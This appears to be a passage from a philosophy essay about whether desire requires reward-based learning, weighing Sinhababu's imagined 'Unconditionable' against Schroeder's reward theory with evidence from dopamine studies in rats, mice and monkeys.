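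All of these theories imply that Una wants tea, assuming that she enjoys imagining it as we do, so the original case can't help us choose between them. Greta's case could if we were confident about it, but many people won't be. It seems natural to say that she is after tea, and odd to add that she doesn't want any. Yet tea doesn't seem to matter to her as it does to Una, and someone who thinks that wanting a thing involves its mattering may hesitate to say that she wants it. Sinhababu's dissertation describes other imaginary creatures without the usual feelings, the Neutrals, and he admits that intuitions about them are "less clear". He tentatively concludes that they lack desires, because what motivates them isn't connected to pleasure and displeasure in the right way.

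The uncertainty about Greta doesn't weaken the argument against the reward theory, because the theory implies that neither traveller wants tea and is false if either does. Sinhababu gave the Unconditionable both motivation and feeling, so people with very different theories of desire can accept them as a counterexample. Greta would have persuaded only those who think motivation is enough for desire. But because the Unconditionable have both, they don't support his own theory, which requires both, over theories that require only one. Against the sufficiency claim, he invented the Creatures of Habit, who learn from reward but never act on a belief about how to get it.

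### What became of the case

After 2008, the Unconditionable seem to drop out of Sinhababu's work. His main interest was defending the Humean theory of motivation, the view that all human action comes from desire together with belief. In his 2009 article, he presented this as a truth about human beings only, and said that for reasons of space he wouldn't discuss "nonactual counterexamples" to it. He meant counterexamples to the Humean theory, not to Schroeder's, so this wasn't a retraction. But because he was now defending a theory only about humans, he didn't have to settle what would count as a desire on another planet.

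His book *Humean Nature* (2017) has the same limited aim. His summary of the book, *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), defends the Humean theory as "an empirical claim about human psychology" and approvingly cites Schroeder on the brain structures behind desire's effects on motivation and pleasure. It doesn't mention the Unconditionable. Neither does his *Reply to Symposiasts* (2018), which answers four critics' objections about the authority of reason, moral judgment, the vividness of mental images and the mechanics of reasoning. *Neil Sinhababu* (2017), detailed notes on the book from Budapest, raises many objections, but none about creatures that can't learn from reward. If the case appears in the book, it probably isn't prominent there.

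Arpaly had an obvious opportunity to answer the case of the Unconditionable when she reviewed Sinhababu's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2018, but she doesn't discuss it. She writes that Sinhababu draws heavily on Schroeder without fully accepting his view, and that he borrows from him the insight that desire has systematic effects on motivation, pleasure and attention. She doesn't list learning among these effects. She criticizes Sinhababu's chapter on desire for being less careful than Schroeder about saying that the effects occur only when other things are equal. For example, some people love to daydream about things they would never do, even for a good bribe. Neither she nor Schroeder appears to have published a reply to the case. Their silence is weak evidence about its merits, since they may never have come across a blog post and a few pages of a dissertation.

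Nothing in Sinhababu's later account of desire suggests that he has changed his mind about Una. In his reply to the critics, he calculates how strongly a desire motivates an action by multiplying the desire's strength by the person's estimate of the action's chance of success. The same calculation works for Una's conative states. If her state towards tea has a strength of 10, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting across the desert to the tea house, the result is 5. If her state towards water has a strength of 4, and she is 90% sure of reaching a nearby well, the result is 3.6, so she sets off across the desert. She can do this even if her experiences never change either strength. But her states must have strengths to begin with, and the formula doesn't explain where those could come from in a creature that has never learned from reward.

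## Whether such creatures are possible: choosing without being reinforced

Sinhababu describes the Unconditionable as born fully formed, so presumably Una's conative states have had their strengths since birth. This explains where the strengths came from, but it doesn't show that a mind could use them for a lifetime without ever adjusting them. A good way to find out is to try to design such a mind.

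### Choosing and updating

The rule for learning from reward changes the value of an option once the learner has tried it. The learner needs another rule to choose an option, and the simplest is to take whichever has the highest value. Suppose Nora's café has a value of 0.83 for her and a rival café has a value of 0.6, so she goes to her own. If the tea there becomes undrinkable, with a reward of 0, and her learning rate is 0.1, the café's value drops over four cups to 0.75, 0.67, 0.61 and then 0.54, which is below the rival's, so she switches.

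If Nora's learning rate is instead zero, the first bad cup still produces a prediction error of −0.83, but the rule multiplies that error by zero, so the value doesn't change. She goes back the next day and the day after that. This is absurdly stubborn, but she is still choosing the option she values most.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a post on an online forum, describes a mind that learns from reward as an agent who acts on her desires and a "little demon" that edits them. When something turns out to be more or less rewarding than her desire for it would suggest, the demon adjusts the desire. If the demon were removed, she would keep the desires she had at the time. But in the post she starts out with no desires, and only the demon can steer her towards particular things in the world, so an agent who had never had a demon would need to get her aims from somewhere else.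 She could be born with them, but that is demanding, since Una couldn't be born with a state directed at tea unless she was also born with some idea of what tea is. This is biologically far-fetched but not contradictory.

### The tea in the other cupboard

Stubbornness alone does not make a chooser one of the Unconditionable. Suppose the tea has always been in the left-hand cupboard, but this morning a flatmate moved it to the right-hand one and told everybody.

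Max, who lives there, chooses using stored action values of 0.9 for reaching left and 0.1 for reaching right. He believes what the flatmate told him, but his beliefs don't affect his choices, so he reaches left and finds the sugar. Because his learning rate is zero, he will do the same tomorrow. Even with a learning rate of 0.1, he would reach left 21 times without success before he tried the other cupboard.

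Una has a conative state towards tea, with a strength of 10, and beliefs about what each action would get her. Yesterday she thought that reaching left had a 95% chance of getting her tea and reaching right had a 5% chance. Multiplying strength by probability gave reaching left a score of 9.5 and reaching right a score of 0.5. After talking to the flatmate, she swaps the probabilities, and the scores swap too. The strength of her state is still 10. She hasn't yet opened a cupboard, and no reward signal has strengthened anything.

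Una is now disposed to reach right, and yesterday she wasn't, because she received new information, not because she was reinforced. Given the same news, she would have gone to the same cupboard even if she had hated tea and wanted to throw it out.

Researchers call Max's design model-free and Una's model-based, but a model-based learner in the usual sense also learns from reward. The one in the forum post plans ahead, using a lifetime of experience to predict how rewarding each outcome will be. Una plans the same way but uses inborn aims instead of those learned predictions.

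The Unconditionable need Una's design. Sinhababu says that they act when they believe an action will bring about what they are after, and Max doesn't act this way. Max would also make a poor counterexample, because many people would doubt that he wants tea when he keeps reaching for the sugar.

Una's aims can be inborn and still vary in strength over the day. According to the forum post, the human brain estimates how much food a plan will bring, and counts this in the plan's favour when the body is hungry and against it when the body is too full. Una could be born with a similar mechanism, so that she loses interest in tea after her fourth cup and regains it by evening without having learned anything.

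A more serious worry is that planning might itself depend on reward. Una can't consider every possible action, so something has to determine which ones she thinks about, and the post suggests that humans need many reward signals per second just to think. But a signal that selects one thought over another reinforces that thought only if it also makes the thought more likely to be selected next time. Una could have signals that select thoughts without reinforcing them.

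### What they would lose

Una's life would still differ from ours in several ways:

- **New habits.** Una would never walk to a café without thinking, as Nora does. She would have to remember each time where it was and why she was going. In this respect, her first day in a new job would never end.
- **Skills refined by practice.** Some of these might survive. In *The Nature of Desire*, the philosopher Peter Railton points out that researchers increasingly explain skills by internal models, which represent how the body and the world behave and can be more or less accurate. If a skateboarder improves partly by finding out how the board responds, Una could improve in that way too. But her successful movements wouldn't become more likely merely because they had succeeded.
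- **Perceptual training.** If Una went blind at forty, she could memorize the Braille alphabet, but unless she was born with a fine enough touch she might never feel the letters clearly.
- **Tastes changed by reward.** Una could try frog legs to be polite, as Marge did, and love them. She could remember that she had loved them and order them again because she was after a delicious meal. But reward couldn't make her want frog legs for their own sake.

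The last of these losses could affect much more than food. Railton notes that adults have intrinsic desires that they didn't have as infants, and it would be sad if Una could never come to care about a new friend except as a means to something. But Sinhababu's description rules out only attachments that form through reinforcement. Creatures might form them in other ways, for example by automatically becoming attached to anyone they had known for a year. Without some such process, Una would have to be born with all her deepest concerns.

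Una could still do much of what people do, including holding a conversation, keeping a promise, following an argument, planning a holiday and learning most of what schools teach. Economists and decision theorists might find her quite familiar because, as Railton explains, standard decision theory expects people to revise their beliefs in light of evidence but takes their basic preferences as given. On some influential views, preferences for things like enjoyment, security and company stay essentially the same throughout life. If that is right, reinforcement mostly gives us habits, skills and ways of getting what we already wanted.

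### Joy and disappointment without learning

The Unconditionable also have feelings about how things turn out, and these feelings seem to involve comparing what happened with what one expected or hoped for. Reinforcement learning also works by comparison, so we might suspect that Una can't have such feelings without it.

Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion*, describes a mechanism that would allow a creature to choose without being reinforced. None of the steps in his example strengthens a habit. Mary wants a politician called Schroiber to become chancellor but believes he will lose. When she learns he has won, one process compares the news with her beliefs and finds a conflict, which produces surprise. Another compares it with her desires and finds a match, which produces happiness. The results of these comparisons also draw her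 attention to the news, delete her false belief, and remove Schroiber's victory from the things she wants, since she now has it.

If Una had the same mechanism, she would be disappointed to hear that the tea house had burned down, because she was after tea, had expected to get it, and now believed she wouldn't. The stronger her state towards tea, the greater her joy would be at getting it. Once she got tea, she would stop looking for it because she believed she had it, not because of how good it was. She would be just as keen on tea the next morning whether the cup had been wonderful or dreadful.

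Reisenzein calls the states on Mary's list "desires", so it would be circular to use his theory to prove that Una has desires. But the mechanism would work the same way whatever we called them. It needs a list of aims and a way to check news against it.

### Schroeder's theory of pleasure

Schroeder could still deny that Una feels pleasure by appealing to his theory that pleasure is a kind of perception. *Unexpected pleasure* describes the capacity to feel pleased or displeased as literally a sense, like sight, with which we perceive net change in the satisfaction of our intrinsic desires. An earlier article, *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* (Schroeder 2001), compares pleasantness with loudness. A terrifying bombardment and an enjoyable rock concert can sound equally loud. Similarly, he thinks, intellectual and sexual pleasures are very different experiences, but as pleasures they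 differ only in intensity and in how they unfold over time.

In the 2004 version of the theory, the change is relative to what the person expected. Sinhababu explains why with the example of a sports fan, who will probably be happier if his team wins by scoring in the last second than if it wins a game it was never in danger of losing. If a win is worth 1 to him, it raises his satisfaction by 0.5 relative to expectation when he thought his team had a 50% chance, but by only 0.05 when he was 95% sure it would win.

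This theory threatens Sinhababu's own account of desire as well as Una's joy. Schroeder argues that a thing is more basic than any representation of it. So if pleasure represents the satisfaction of desires, we have to explain pleasure in terms of desire. Defining desire partly by its connection to pleasure, as Sinhababu does, would then be circular.

Sinhababu's reply that people can enjoy things they were certain of getting has support beyond the diner and her favourite dessert. A good massage is also very pleasant even if one knew exactly what was coming. It would be strange to say that massages fool people into feeling that things are going better than they are, as drugs may. His best example is that getting a tattoo hurts even if a woman knew in advance that it would, and even though each prick of the needle brings her closer to the picture she wants.

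Schroeder's slow gut-level expectations could explain these cases too. He thinks they could also explain why people used to hardship take such pleasure in small comforts, and why people with easy lives are so sensitive to small pains. Sinhababu finds the idea ad hoc. He suggests that people with easy lives may pay more attention to pain, have softer skin, or make more fuss about it. It isn't clear how much of this defence is Schroeder's own, because Sinhababu says only that the slow system "would allow him" to deal with the dessert and the tattoo, and Katz complains that the book doesn't discuss fully expected pleasure.

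The charge that the idea is ad hoc seems a little unfair, since Schroeder suggested something like it in the 2001 article. He proposed there that we measure changes in satisfaction from a baseline, roughly an average over the recent past. If the diner has her dessert once a week and it is worth 1, her daily average is about 0.14, so the dessert exceeds it by 0.86, however certain she was of getting it. If she had the dessert every day, her average would rise to 1 and her pleasure should vanish. People do tire of daily treats, but plenty enjoy their morning coffee for decades. Schroeder could say that the average is taken over minutes, so that ten minutes of coffee still stand out from the rest of the day. But then nearly any brief pleasure would exceed the average, and the theory would be hard to test.

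Even if the theory is true of us, it gives us reason to doubt Una's joy only if we assume that she has no desires. But Schroeder also treats pleasure as evidence of desire. He recommends that people who can't decide between two options toss a coin and notice whether the result pleases them. If it does, they probably wanted that option. If Una tossed a coin between tea and water and was pleased when it came up tea, the same test would suggest that she wanted tea.

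Schroeder could insist that she is under an illusion. But an illusion is a mistake by a sense that usually gets things right, and on his view neither Una nor any of her ancestors has ever had a desire to perceive. It is then hard to see why her joy should represent the satisfaction of desires when it actually tracks her success in getting what she is after. It would be simpler for him to say that she has some other feeling that resembles pleasure. He allows for something like this in a footnote to the 2001 article. If other individuals' feelings had different underlying structures, he writes, his theory might cover only the pleasures of those built like him, though he is reluctant to draw that conclusion. But a theory that covers only creatures like us can't establish that Una feels no pleasure.

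Carruthers offers a different theory of pleasure in *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes a book published in 2025. He argues that philosophers who explain pleasure by desire have the explanation backwards. On his view, pleasure represents how good something is for survival and reproduction, and to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in. Una could then feel pleasure without having desires first, and if the thought of tea came with pleasure built in, she would desire tea. However, Carruthers says that pleasure both guides decisions and helps us learn what is valuable, and Una's pleasure could only guide decisions.

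### Four kinds of lack

A creature could lack the capacity for reinforcement learning in several ways, and the reward theory doesn't treat them all alike.

Una has never had the machinery. According to the theory, she has never desired anything.

Otto had a working reward system and wanted tea just as Nora does. Then an illness destroyed the system. Real damage of this kind tends to weaken motivation too, so suppose that something else in Otto sustains his motivation and feelings. The reward theory identifies his desires with the way his reward system was organised, so it implies that he lost all of them when the system was destroyed, even though he had one in the past. If he was walking to the café at the time and kept going, the theory implies that he no longer wanted tea when he arrived.

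Petra's reward system still sends out signals, but nothing in her changes in response. Like Nora with a learning rate of zero, she registers every prediction error without learning from it. Whether Petra has desires under the theory depends on which statement of it we use. In 2004, Schroeder required only that representations tend to contribute to a reinforcement signal, and Petra's do. In a 2014 passage quoted by Pober, Arpaly and Schroeder say that a reward is a reward because it "triggers a specific sort of learning", and nothing does that in Petra.

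In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan holds that producing the signal is what matters. Tan thinks a creature that couldn't act could still constitute sunshine as a reward, even though it would have no dispositions to act for rewards to strengthen. Tan then applies the reward theory to actor-critic programs, in which one part selects actions while another predicts reward and produces the errors that train both. Tan concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires. If so, a program that kept computing errors after its programmers switched off the training might keep its desires. An otherwise identical program that stopped computing errors would have none, although both would always choose the same actions.

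The reward theory faces an awkward result whether or not Petra has desires. Suppose that her signals have no other effects and that she is otherwise like Una. If Petra has desires, then she wants tea and Una doesn't, though the only difference between them is a signal that does nothing. If Petra has no desires, it seems to follow that Nora would have none while a drug stopped her brain from learning from reward for an afternoon. But it would be odd to say that she wanted nothing that afternoon, when she answered her letters and went out for tea. A reward theorist could compare the drugged Nora to someone asleep, since her machinery is intact and will work again when the drug wears off. This is a reasonable answer about Nora, but it doesn't apply to Petra, whose condition is permanent. Critics of the theory would do better to rely on Una, because she has no signal whose role could be disputed.

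Ivo's reward system works perfectly and is set up so that tea would be a reward for him, but he has been unconscious all his life and nothing has ever triggered it. Pober quotes Schroeder's claim that to desire something is to be organised so that representations of it will contribute to reward signals "if they occur". On this view, Ivo wants tea if he can represent it, even though he has never done, felt or learned anything. On Pober's revised theory, he probably doesn't want it, because his reward system would need to have linked tea with some sign of tea, and forming such links normally takes repeated experience.

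### Railton's case for learning in desire

Railton offers a different reason for thinking that something is wrong with Una. In his chapter for Lauria and Deonna, he argues that desire has a built-in tendency to learn from experience, just as belief does. He begins with belief, following David Hume. To believe something is to have a degree of confidence in it, which leads us to expect certain things and grows or shrinks as those expectations succeed or fail. Imagining is different, because we can go on imagining a heavy object floating in the air whatever the evidence. Railton proposes that a desire for P has a similar structure:

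1. It includes a degree of positive feeling towards the idea of P.
2. This feeling produces and regulates an expectation that P will be satisfying or beneficial, along with a matching degree of motivation to bring P about.
3. The feeling tends to grow or shrink depending on whether experience meets, exceeds or disappoints the expectation.

He illustrates this with a young lawyer who has always wanted to become a partner in a leading New York firm. She succeeds ahead of schedule and discovers that it isn't the life she wants. A defender of the orthodox view would say that she learned only by changing her beliefs. On this view, she wanted a satisfying life throughout and found out that being a partner wasn't a way to get one. Una could learn this as easily as anyone.

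Railton replies that a belief can be right while the desire that goes with it is wrong, and vice versa. Hume noticed that people who are fully convinced that a distant good is greater will often choose a lesser one nearby. Their belief is already correct, so they can't fix the desire by correcting the belief. Desires can be learned even though they aren't true or false. Being 70% confident of rain isn't true or false either, and people can still learn to be more or less confident.

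He also argues that a creature whose motivation didn't respond to the results of its actions "would be a danger to itself and others". Suppose that Una was born with a state of strength 10 towards a kind of berry that often makes her ill, and a state of strength 12 towards staying well. She knows she will get the berries if she reaches for them, so eating them scores 10. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that they will make her ill, leaving them alone scores 10.8, so she walks past. But at a bush where she puts the risk at 80%, leaving them alone scores only 9.6, so she eats them. After a few bad nights, Nora's liking for the berries might have fallen from 10 to 2, and she would no longer be tempted at either bush. Una can protect herself by reasoning, but she has to get the odds right every time, because the temptation never fades. If she were drawn to something harmful and cared about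 nothing else that counted against it, she would never stop.

So Una's way of life is risky, particularly if her surroundings change, but that doesn't make her impossible. Railton uses the advantages of learning to help explain why evolution built desire as it did, and he claims to have shown only that learning is possible in core cases of desire. He also describes the dangerous creature as having mental states that can motivate action, which is all that the first premise of Sinhababu's argument needs. But his definition of desire conflicts with the third premise, that Una's state is a desire, because her feelings about tea never grow stronger or weaker in response to what she drinks. The definition doesn't vindicate Schroeder either, because it makes feeling and motivation parts of desire alongside learning. A creature that learned from reward but was never moved to do anything would therefore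 have no desires.

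## Motivation and learning in animal and human brains

Una acts on her aims but never learns from reward. Whether a real brain could work this way depends partly on whether the same mechanisms produce both motivation and reward learning. Schroeder thinks they do, and his argument from a common cause rests on evidence about the dopamine system.

### Damage, drugs and the seat of pleasure

The loss of motivation in severe Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-producing cells, is part of that evidence. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes rats whose dopamine neurons researchers had destroyed almost completely. These rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them.

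According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stimulating the reward system with drugs or electrodes can cause pleasure, and the system tends to be active when pleasure occurs. However, some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system. Extra dopamine also isn't always pleasant. People with Parkinson's disease have reported pleasure and well-being after taking L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, but healthy people don't get these feelings from it. *Rewarding properties of L-Dopa in experimental parkinsonism* concludes from this contrast, and from experiments on mice, that L-dopa acts like a stimulant only in a brain that has lost dopamine.

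Katz thinks the claims about pleasure are the weakest part of Schroeder's neuroscience. Schroeder places pleasure in one region near the front of the brain, the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, which he thinks the dopamine signal normally activates. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Katz reports that the studies Schroeder cites for this view don't assert it. He also cites a 2003 study of people with damage to the cingulate cortex. Their emotions were unstable, and sometimes both their good and bad feelings were stronger than before. This would be surprising if they had lost the region that produces pleasure, and Katz suggests that parts of the region may regulate feelings without producing them.

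Katz also doubts that dopamine signals that one's desires are being satisfied better than expected, as Schroeder's theory of pleasure requires. Dopamine neurons respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as to reward, and 14% of them fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when the animal seems to have some chance of control. Katz thinks the signal has more to do with an opportunity or a challenge than with satisfaction.

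Schroeder denies that pleasure has any special power to move us, because the region where he locates it has no direct connection to the part of the brain that selects movements. Katz replies that the region has other connections, including some through the ventral striatum, which is important for motivation. If pleasure can influence action by such a route, some of desire's effects may not come from the dopamine system. None of this undermines the evidence that animals stop seeking food when they lose nearly all their dopamine.

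### From the juice to the light

Early evidence that dopamine is a learning signal came from experiments on monkeys. In one that Pober describes, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues gave monkeys two levers and a light. When the light blinked, pressing the left lever delivered apple juice and pressing the right one delivered nothing. At first the monkeys pressed both levers erratically, and their dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the burst came when the light blinked instead of when the juice arrived.

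To explain this, theorists allow expectations to change from moment to moment. Leaving aside the fact that animals value later rewards less, the prediction error becomes:

prediction error = reward received now + reward still expected − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose the juice is worth 1. On the first day, the monkey hasn't learned that the light predicts juice, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. Halfway through training, the light raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 0.5, so there is an error of 0.5 at the light and another of 0.5 when the juice turns out better than expected. By the end, the light raises the expectation to 1. The error is then 1 at the light, which the monkey still can't predict, and 0 at the juice.

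The calculations fit the recordings well, but the burst at the light also comes just before the monkey reaches for the lever, so it could be prompting that movement, teaching the monkey for next time, or both. Berridge and Robinson favour the first possibility. They think dopamine gives things "incentive salience", which makes them attract an animal's attention and draw the animal towards them. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks because it needn't be conscious, and distinguish it from "liking" a thing once one has it. They also point out that some of the monkey experiments ran for 10,000 to 30,000 trials, by which time pressing the lever may have become an automatic habit. Researchers can't tell what the burst is for from recordings alone, so they have to interfere with the neurons.

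### Rats that like sugar but won't eat it

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a poison that kills dopamine neurons, and ten others with a harmless solution. They reported results only for the twelve poisoned rats that refused all food throughout the first set of tests. Eight of these had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, and three had lost more than 99% in both the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens. These are two of the main brain regions that receive dopamine.

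The rats wouldn't eat, so the researchers squirted liquids into their mouths through a tube and filmed their faces. A rat that likes a taste sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, whereas one that dislikes it gapes and shakes its head. The poisoned rats showed as many signs of liking sugar as the other rats did, and more for a strong solution than for a weak one. They also showed as much disgust at bitter quinine as the others. Losing dopamine apparently hadn't reduced their enjoyment of tastes.

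The next experiment tested learning. The researchers gave eight of the poisoned rats and seven healthy ones an unfamiliar sweet drink, then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three rounds, both groups had gone from liking the drink to showing disgust, and had changed to the same degree. One of the three rats with the least dopamine showed as many signs of liking as before, but all three showed more disgust.

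Berridge and Robinson conclude that rats need dopamine for "wanting" but not for "liking" or for learning new likes and dislikes. This is awkward for Schroeder because, if the dopamine system's essential function were to drive learning, we might expect destroying it to abolish learning and perhaps leave some motivation. These rats seem to have lost their motivation but kept at least some ability to learn.

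But he could fairly reply that the rats learned that a drink was bad, and the separate punishment system he believes in might have produced that learning. The rats also didn't have to do anything to get the drink, so the experiment didn't test whether success could strengthen an action. A rat might come to find a drink disgusting and still be unable to acquire a habit like Nora's of walking to her café.

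### A maze, caffeine and the problem of performance

It is hard to test whether an animal without dopamine can learn to get food, because it doesn't try to get any. If it never reaches the right end of a maze, it may have learned nothing, or it may know where the food is and not go.

Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) found a way round this in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*. They used mice with a genetic change that left them without dopamine, and put them in a T-shaped maze containing food. Before the learning session, the researchers gave some of the mice caffeine, which made them active without involving dopamine. On a later day they gave the same mice L-dopa to restore their dopamine, and the mice then showed that they had learned where the food was. A comment in the same issue, *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine*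 (2005), describes their learning as normal. The review *Dopamine in the Brain* adds that dopamine-deficient mice did about as well as ordinary mice when they had L-dopa from the start.

This is better evidence against Schroeder than the rats' disgust, because the mice learned about something good and used what they learned to get it. But they may have learned the fact that food was in a certain arm of the maze and later acted on it. If so, they learned the way Una does when her flatmate tells her about the cupboards, and nothing had to reinforce turning into that arm.

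Other experiments on mice suggest that dopamine does matter for learning what to do. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that dopamine-deficient mice could again learn actions from their results after researchers restored the signal to one part of the brain. The restored dopamine might, however, have made the mice more willing to perform the action. *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* describes mice in which researchers switched off a gene that dopamine neurons need for normal dopamine release. These mice learned two versions of a T-maze more slowly than ordinary mice, one with the food always in the same arm and one with a visual cue marking the right arm. The delay suggests that dopamine contributes to learning, even though the mice could still learn without its normal release.

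The results would be consistent if mice could learn where things are without dopamine but needed it to form habits efficiently. This would help Schroeder, who is interested in reinforcement, not learning in general. It would also mean that the maze study doesn't show reinforcement learning without dopamine, though it may seem to.

### The salt lever

An animal's motivation can also change before it has had a chance to learn anything new. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to avoid a metal lever. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who worked on the 1998 experiments, or Siobhan Robinson, who worked on the maze.) Each time the lever slid out of the wall, the rat received a pulse of salt solution in its mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by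 nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, though they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. They were no keener than before on the sugar lever, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever partly lost its appeal.

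The simple rule for learning from reward can't produce this. Suppose the lever's value had dropped to −1, the salt was now worth 1 to the rats, and their learning rate was 0.1. The first pleasant taste would have raised the lever's value to −0.8, and it would have taken seven tastes to raise it above zero, but the rats needed none. Robinson and Berridge conclude that an animal works out how attractive a cue is when it encounters the cue, by combining what it has learned about the cue with the present state of its body.

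Una could do the same if she knew that the lever brought salt, since her inborn aims can also vary with her body's needs. Unlike her, the rats could learn from reward and had spent days learning what the lever meant. But the change in their motivation on that last morning didn't depend on new learning.

The result is a bigger problem for the simple learning rule than for the reward theory. Schroeder already treats hunger as serving a lasting desire to keep the body's chemistry at the right level, and he could say the same about a craving for salt. Recordings from rats give him some support. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neuron activity fell below normal when rats tasted salt in ordinary circumstances. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced peaks larger than those the researchers had previously seen for sugar. So the taste of salt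 can act as a punishment or a reward, depending on what the body needs.

The rats' behavior is harder for Pober to explain. If a desire is the reward system's expectation of reward, that expectation must have become positive before the rats had any pleasant experience of the salt. He could say that the body's needs affect the expectation directly, but he would then have to accept that part of it isn't learned.

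### Reward as information

Even when a reward changes what an animal chooses next, dopamine may not be responsible. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained eighteen mice on a two-step game and analysed more than 180,000 trials. A mouse first chose left or right. One choice led to a top port 80% of the time and a bottom port otherwise, and the odds were reversed for the other choice. For stretches of the game, one port gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the better port changed from time to time.

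Suppose that left usually leads to the top, but a mouse goes left, ends up at the bottom by chance, and gets a reward there. Simple reinforcement would make it more likely to go left again. The mice tended to go right instead, which makes sense because right usually leads to the bottom. They seemed to understand that the two ports were linked, and that a reward at one meant a reward at the other was less likely.

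The mice's dopamine behaved much like a prediction error and responded strongly to rewards. To test whether it caused the changes in choice, the researchers used light to activate the dopamine neurons of seven other mice on a quarter of trials. Activating the neurons as the mice learned whether they had won had no detectable effect on their next choice. The results were about 21 times more probable if the stimulation had no effect on choices than if it worked like a reward. Silencing the neurons at the same moment in another group also had no detectable effect. However, mice started the next trial sooner after a burst of dopamine at the outcome, so the burst seems to have made them quicker to act without changing what they chose.

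These mice were using reward as evidence, and Una could too. If the owner of a tea house buys either good leaves or bad ones for the whole week, Una can infer from a superb cup that tomorrow's will probably be good, even if nothing reinforces her habit of going there.

But the mice could also learn by reinforcement. When the researchers activated the same neurons just after the first choice, the mice became more likely to repeat it. The mice had also practiced a great deal before the experiment, and reinforcement may have taught them how to use what they inferred. The researchers built a computer model along these lines, in which one part learned to predict what would happen next and another learned by reinforcement which actions led to reward. After they fixed all the connections so that the model could no longer learn, it still changed its choices as the better port changed. In this respect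 the model is more like Otto, who lost his reward system after years of using it, than Una, who never had one.

Some other evidence fits this result. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues point out that drugs acting on dopamine often have little or no effect on learning in tasks where subjects choose between rewards. If dopamine mostly affects learning slowly, over many sessions, a drug taken for an afternoon might well leave someone's choices unchanged.

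### The dispute over what dopamine signals

In their review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the idea that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward one of the most influential in neuroscience, but acknowledge that it is controversial. Much of the recent controversy concerns *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, in which Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals learn by looking back. A mouse that has just received sugar checks whether a tone came before the sugar more often than chance would explain, rather than asking how often the tone leads to sugar. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

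The two ideas usually predict the same thing, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where their predictions differ. In the simplest case, they gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random, on average every twelve seconds. The dopamine response to each drop grew over time in every mouse. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should have shrunk a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, the opposite of what the prediction-error account implies.

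In another test, mice had always received sugar three seconds after a tone, until the researchers permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice learned the new timing quickly. If dopamine signalled prediction errors, it should have dipped when three seconds passed without sugar, but it didn't. When the researchers stopped giving sugar after the tone, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone kept triggering dopamine release long afterwards. According to Jeong and colleagues, this is because a tone that is no longer followed by sugar may still have come before all the sugar the mouse has ever had.

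Qian and colleagues used a similar test to argue against the backward-looking model. If a tone still leads to sugar but the mouse also gets extra sugar at other times, the tone becomes less informative. They found that the extra sugar weakened the response to the tone more when it came without warning than when it followed another cue, and argued that animals must therefore be predicting forwards. Defenders of the backward-looking model reply in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice may have treated the cues as much the same. If so, sugar after a different cue would still have fitted the rule that a cue comes before sugar. This explanation is possible, but it was proposed after the result, and the disagreement continues.

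The timing of rewards poses another problem for the standard account. With a fixed learning rate, Nora learns the same amount from ten cups of tea whether she drinks them in a day or a month. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount animals learn from each reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. Giving more rewards in a fixed period therefore didn't increase the total amount learned, even when the number of rewards varied twentyfold. The backward-looking model predicts this pattern without modification, while the standard rule could fit it if the learning rate depended on the time between rewards.

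Schroeder doesn't need the standard equation to be right, because he leaves it to future theories of learning to say exactly what a reward signal is. But the kind of learning that dopamine drives does matter to his theory. If Jeong and colleagues are right, a mouse that licks at the tone has learned what causes sugar. Una can learn such things too, if something in her picks out sugar as worth explaining. Conditioning in real animals would then look more like the factual learning that Sinhababu allows his creatures than the automatic strengthening he denies them.

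Some dopamine signals may not be about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which of several neutral cues went together. The dopamine tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues, and later their errors in predicting reward. These recordings make it harder to argue that dopamine signals are only about reward, though they don't show that the rats needed dopamine to learn about the cues.

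*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* interfered with the dopamine system in mice and found a signal in one part of the striatum that strengthens whatever the animal repeatedly does in response to a sound, regardless of the outcome. If every dopamine signal that strengthened a disposition made something a reward, a mouse would desire whatever it was in the habit of doing. Schroeder can avoid this conclusion because his theory requires a signal about how well things are going. But he then has to identify the part of the dopamine system that carries such a signal and show that this part, rather than its neighbours, underlies action and pleasure.

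### Two jobs for one system
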